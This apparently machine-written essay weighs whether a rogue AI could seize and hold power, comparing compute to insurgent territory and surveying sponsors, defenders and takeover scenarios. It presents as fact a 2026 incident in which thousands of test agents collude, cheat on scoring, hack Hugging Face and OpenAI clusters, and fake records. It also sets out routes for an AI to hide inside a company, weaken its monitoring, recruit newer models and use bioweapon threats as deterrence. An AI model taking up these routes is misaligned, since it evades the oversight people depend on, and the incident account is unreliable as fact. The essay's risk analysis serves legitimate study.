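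How long an AI needed people would depend more on robots and factories than on its intelligence. A very intelligent system might design better robots quickly, but factories run by people would have to build the first ones. Companies and armies are already trying to automate that work for their own purposes, so an AI that could wait might not have to organise the change itself.

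## Whether an AI would need territory, a sponsor and a weak opponent

An AI would have to run on somebody's computers while it waited for companies to automate their factories. Its equivalent of holding territory would be keeping those computers powered and working while someone tried to switch them off.

### Computers as territory

Being present somewhere is much easier than controlling it. The IRA was present in Belfast but did not control the city, and an AI that has broken into a company's server is in a similar position. It can use the machine, but the owner can still unplug it.

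A large model also needs servers with several specialised chips, because its files probably take up hundreds of gigabytes. These servers use a lot of electricity and break fairly often. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and that faulty chips caused 148 of them. At that rate, if each fault had destroyed a chip, about 6 percent of the chips would fail in a year and almost half within ten years. Software restarted the training nearly every time, but it couldn't physically replace a chip.

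An AI that seized a data centre would still depend on very few companies for replacement chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Robots might eventually do the repairs. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that if robots take over the upkeep of infrastructure, too few trained people may be left to restore it after an attack. The paper is about places such as American ports, but a rogue AI would have the same problem if its robots broke down.

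### Hidden copies and large data centres

An AI can copy itself, unlike a guerrilla. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI could spread to every server it had access to. Destroying it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet. A copy stored on a disk doesn't need electricity until something starts it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three ways of fighting an AI that had already spread around the world. Governments could set off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, shut down the global internet, or use specialised AI against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of these options was reliable and that any of them could do catastrophic damage to everyone else.

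Large data centres are much easier to find. *AI #134* quotes analysts who counted 119 chillers at xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis in August 2025 and estimated that these could cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put the site's power capacity at about 946 megawatts a year later.

A server with eight advanced chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. An AI hiding on a thousand such servers would use about 10 megawatts, a twentieth of what the Memphis site could cool in 2025 and about 1 percent of its capacity in 2026. Scattered copies would therefore be hard to destroy but short of computing power. A large data centre would be as exposed to bombing as the Islamic State's oil wells were. If future models needed much less hardware, the hidden copies could do far more.

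### Two older arguments

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that avoids this problem through secrecy. It first becomes much better than people at designing AI. It then behaves cooperatively while secretly gathering money, influence and computers. It acts openly only once nobody can stop it, and it may begin by killing everyone with weapons it has already spread around the world. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". In this scenario the AI never defends territory, because its opponents don't know what it is planning until it is ready to destroy them.

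Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not need to be much cleverer than people to defeat them if there were enough copies of it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies might then recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities might not notice that the AI had a headquarters.

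The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would start out on the developer's computers, which the developer can switch off, so they would fairly soon need a headquarters outside the developer's control. The Taliban had a similar refuge in Pakistan, but a state protected it. Without that protection, a rented building full of servers would be safe only until the police found it.

### Running without maintainers

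In 2025 a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that no scenario would conclusively work, then looked for one that did.

The team concluded that nuclear war would leave some survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a combination of pathogens could kill close to 100 percent, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. A few hundred million tons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them produced without anyone stopping it.

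The team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who supported it were gone. The last would be necessary because the AI would still have to deal with survivors after society began to collapse.

Extinction is a harder goal than takeover, so the study doesn't show that an AI would fail to seize power. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could gain control first and then take as long as it liked to kill people. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it depends on the AI being able to get control and keep it. In the meantime, the AI would have to keep the power stations staffed or replace the staff.

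### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts responded to an imaginary AI attack. RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months from the spring of 2025. The four groups included 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, for a total of 50 people. They played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions that required no preparation.

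In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

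The players struggled to choose a response without knowing who had attacked. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks, which they could hardly seek while treating China as the attacker. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down dangerous machines selectively, and wanted a list of what to unplug first. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to destroy robots, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

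RAND wrote the rogue AI's spread into the scenario, so nobody had to work out how the agents got into the factories, who delivered the raw materials or what happened when a machine broke. Many players said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. A tabletop exercise can show how officials reason about such an attack, but not whether an AI could carry it out.

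It is still useful evidence about the opponent. A strong government might do little against an AI for several days because it was preparing to fight another country. The Islamic State's enemies also distrusted one another, but they knew whom they were fighting.

### What agents have done so far

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that test some of the skills an AI would need to spread by itself. The tasks covered getting money and computing power, copying a model out of its developer's systems, setting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 types of task when it had ten attempts. The models could rent servers and copy themselves past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The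 institute later reported that success rates on simplified tasks had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. The models tested are now old, and the tests took place in controlled settings.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of newer agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used a shared software store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

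The agents' coordination was impressive. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But the agents also got in one another's way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

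The agents got control of many computers but did not keep it for long. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. That day a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and the investigators don't know why. The main coordinators of the attack were gone by the morning. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs. It later quarantined the main model.

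The agents used other people's computers until the owners noticed. This doesn't show they were incapable of more, since they were trying to pass a test and had little reason to prepare for a fight over the computers. Wijk and colleagues also studied only the period up to 13 July.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, said in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power. The July attack was extreme, but it doesn't clearly contradict that statement. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that to do so they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The July agents did hide some actions. About 7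 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, though the ones they found were small and obvious tests.

### Possible sponsors

OpenAI unwittingly sponsored the July agents by supplying computers and electricity and by repeatedly starting new agents. When it rebuilt the software store in early July after an outage, it wiped the agents' first message board, but agents in the next round of tests had a new one by 8 July.

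Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a future AI could take power by exploiting this kind of help. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she gives her personal view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. The company would keep buying chips and handing more of its work to the agents until they effectively ran it. If governments and armies depended on the company's systems by then, the agents could seize power over them too.

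The percentage is an impression, and it mostly reflects how much more ambitious and cooperative these agents were than earlier ones, not how close they came to keeping anything. That matters less on Cotra's route, because the company itself would protect the computers for as long as it didn't know what was running on them. It would stop as soon as it found out, if it still could, whereas Pakistan knew what it was sheltering and had its own reasons to continue. The company's staff have good reason to look harder after July, but Cotra says future agents may also hide better.

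A state could offer an AI much more than a company could. It could provide land, power stations and soldiers to guard them, and an attack on the AI's data centres there might start a war. A government that was falling behind its rivals might accept help from an AI it didn't fully trust, much as Pakistan backed the Taliban as insurance against India. The government would probably believe it controlled the AI, but Pakistan's relations with the Taliban since 2021 suggest that such a belief can be badly wrong.

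Paying customers are the easiest sponsors to find. An AI could write software for companies that didn't know they had hired an AI, and use the income to rent servers. Customers wouldn't defend those servers, and banks could freeze the payments. But if thousands of businesses relied on the AI's work, a government would hesitate to shut the AI down. The players in RAND's exercise already worried about what their emergency measures would do to the economy.

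### Defenders with their own AI

Insurgents often won because the government's soldiers stopped fighting. An AI might face other AI systems as capable as itself, and its opponents would probably have many more of them.

Paul Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) considers a case in which people control 99 percent of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1 percent. If people have AI of equal ability, they can copy whatever strategy the rogue AI uses, and should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the future. To gain more than its 1 percent share, the rogue AI would need to be able to do something that people could not.

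Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. For example, people's own AI might not really be on their side. People are also physically fragile, so an AI that doesn't care about human life could threaten them with an engineered plague, and they couldn't make an equivalent threat in return.

The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would police one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task. But a model called GPT-5.6 Sol later helped investigators search the agents' records and find faked entries, though it missed some. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’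 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The same model can apparently help either side, depending on its task and the agents around it.

Defenders could also make their systems harder to break into. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure, even from an AI far more capable than people. If that worked, it would also stop a state or company from using such an AI to take over.

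Governments might weaken their own defence in an emergency. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to isolate data centres that the rogue AI might have entered, but in every session some also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence. If they shut down too much, they would lose the systems best able to find the rogue AI's hidden copies.

### What a small lead would provide

An AI could be well ahead of everyone in one dangerous field and ordinary in the rest. That lead would let it hurt people, but how much else the AI gained from it would depend on the field.

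| Need | Lead in biological weapons only | Lead in hacking only | Large lead in most fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electricity | Might deter an attack on a site it already has | Can steal computing time until the owner notices | Could build its own sites and perhaps defend them |
| Repairs and spare parts | Worse off if technicians die | Could order parts with stolen money | Could design robots, but would need time to build them |
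| Sponsor | Could threaten people into helping | Could replace some of the money | Might not need one |
| Weak opponent | Could cause panic, or unite its enemies | Could disrupt networks for a while | Could defeat many opponents |

Biological weapons fit the pattern of terrorism most closely. An AI could kill huge numbers of people with them without gaining any computers. A threat might help it more than an attack. If a government believed that bombing a data centre would set off a pandemic, it might decide not to, just as other states are wary of attacking North Korea. But North Korea already had a territory and an army when it built its nuclear weapons. It is also usually easier to deter people from attacking a place than to force them to deliver spare parts there for years.

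A lead in hacking is more useful, because the places an AI needs to occupy are computers. The July agents used their skills to gain access, which gave them more machines to work from. Hacking could also bring in money, replacing part of what a sponsor provides. It works less well for keeping access, because defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, and a technician can disconnect a server without being skilled in computer security.

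The United States had a much clearer lead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Japan surrendered within days of being bombed with two of them, but the United States still sent several hundred thousand soldiers to occupy the country and left most of the Japanese ministries running. The monopoly did not stop the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Soviet blockade of Berlin that began a few months later. American leaders might have got more from it if they had been willing to start another war, and for much of that time they had only a few dozen bombs. The case shows that a country with a large lead in one weapon can still need soldiers and a working administration to control another country, though it doesn't prove that such a lead can never be enough.

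A broader lead would make up for more of the missing conditions. An AI that was also far ahead in robotics, persuasion and military planning could repair its own machines, recruit protectors and defeat armies. It would still need time to turn its designs into factories, and a government that noticed early could cut off the electricity first.

### If every opponent fell at once

A strong objection to all of this is that an AI might not need to hold ground. Insurgents need to because the army can come back, as the French did in Kabylia. If an AI could cripple every government, army and rival AI within a few hours, it wouldn't have to keep anyone out. No insurgent has ever had that ability, so we can't judge from the history of insurgency whether such an attack would work.

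*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI without microscopic self-copying machines would first have to take over one country in secret, perhaps by advising a leader who served as its puppet. The AI would then spend about a year building robots that could build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It would attack everyone else only after that, using several diseases at once, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. In this scenario, the AI needs a country and a cooperative government before the attack, though it doesn't need to hold ground afterwards.

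The AI might instead attack first and build later. Its chips could last for years at the failure rate Meta's figures suggest. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, because most power stations need staff and many need regular fuel deliveries. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could run for much longer. The AI would then have a few years to develop robots that could maintain the site and eventually replace its chips, while any survivors looked for it. This seems possible only if some capable robots were already there when it attacked.

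The objection is strongest in a world that already depends on AI. If armies, power companies and repair firms all used the same system, that system could disable its opponents by refusing to work for them, while leaving the machines it needed intact. People would already have given it territory and a sponsor, so it would not have to win either.

Secrecy would be essential in all these versions, and the events of July are mixed evidence about how long it could last. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the company didn't understand what was happening until 20 July, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people. Building thousands of robots and a chip factory would be much harder to overlook.
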